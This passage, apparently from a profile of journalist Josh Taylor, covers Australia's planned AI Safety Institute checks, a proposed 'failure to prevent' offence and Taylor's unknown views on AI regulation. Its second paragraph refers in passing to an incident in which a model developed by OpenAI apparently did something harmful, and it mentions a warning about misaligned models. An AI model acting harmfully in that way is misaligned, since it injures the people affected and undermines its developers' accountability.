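The AI Safety Institute would carry out the checks, and companies that refused them would face penalties, but the institute would still not be the regulator. The Australian Computer Society, which represents technology workers, asked where the government would find enough qualified people. This was a serious question because some experts already thought the institute's budget was too small.

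The government also accepted 18 recommendations from a rapid review of the incident. One was to consider changing the criminal law, possibly by adding a "failure to prevent" offence. A company would commit this offence if a model it had developed did something harmful that the company had not taken reasonable steps to prevent. This would address the liability problem Bello y Villarino and Fraser had raised, because prosecutors could examine the company's precautions instead of trying to explain the model's behaviour. Some Australian experts had called for OpenAI to be prosecuted. When a reporter asked whether the company had escaped charges because it had not technically broken the law, Albanese did not answer directly.

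The plan revives parts of Husic's guardrails, particularly testing and accountability, but seems narrower. Husic's proposal would have covered an employer using AI to choose staff. The November announcement mainly concerned companies that develop advanced models, and it is unclear what duties, if any, businesses using those models would have.

It is unclear whether Taylor covered the breach or the planned regulator, though both subjects closely fit his earlier work on government data. The breach became public in September and the government announced the regulator in November, after the last articles in the *Josh Taylor* profile.

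### Taylor's own views on AI

Taylor's own views on AI and how governments should regulate it are also not known. He has written opinion before, including the columns that won him a prize in 2014, but no signed column, interview or post giving his views on AI has come to light. The warning about misaligned models came from Charlton, the prediction of a crash from Doctorow, and the demand for a moratorium from campaigners and the Greens.

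His choice of stories gives only a weak hint of why he keeps reporting on AI regulation. Several are about people who did not agree to something, such as patients whose doctors record them or residents near a planned data centre. But editors and events also shape what a news reporter covers, and some of his other AI articles from July 2026 have little to do with harm. One was about the software company Atlassian limiting what its staff spend on AI, and another was about an Australian company certifying that a human had written the Pope's speeches.
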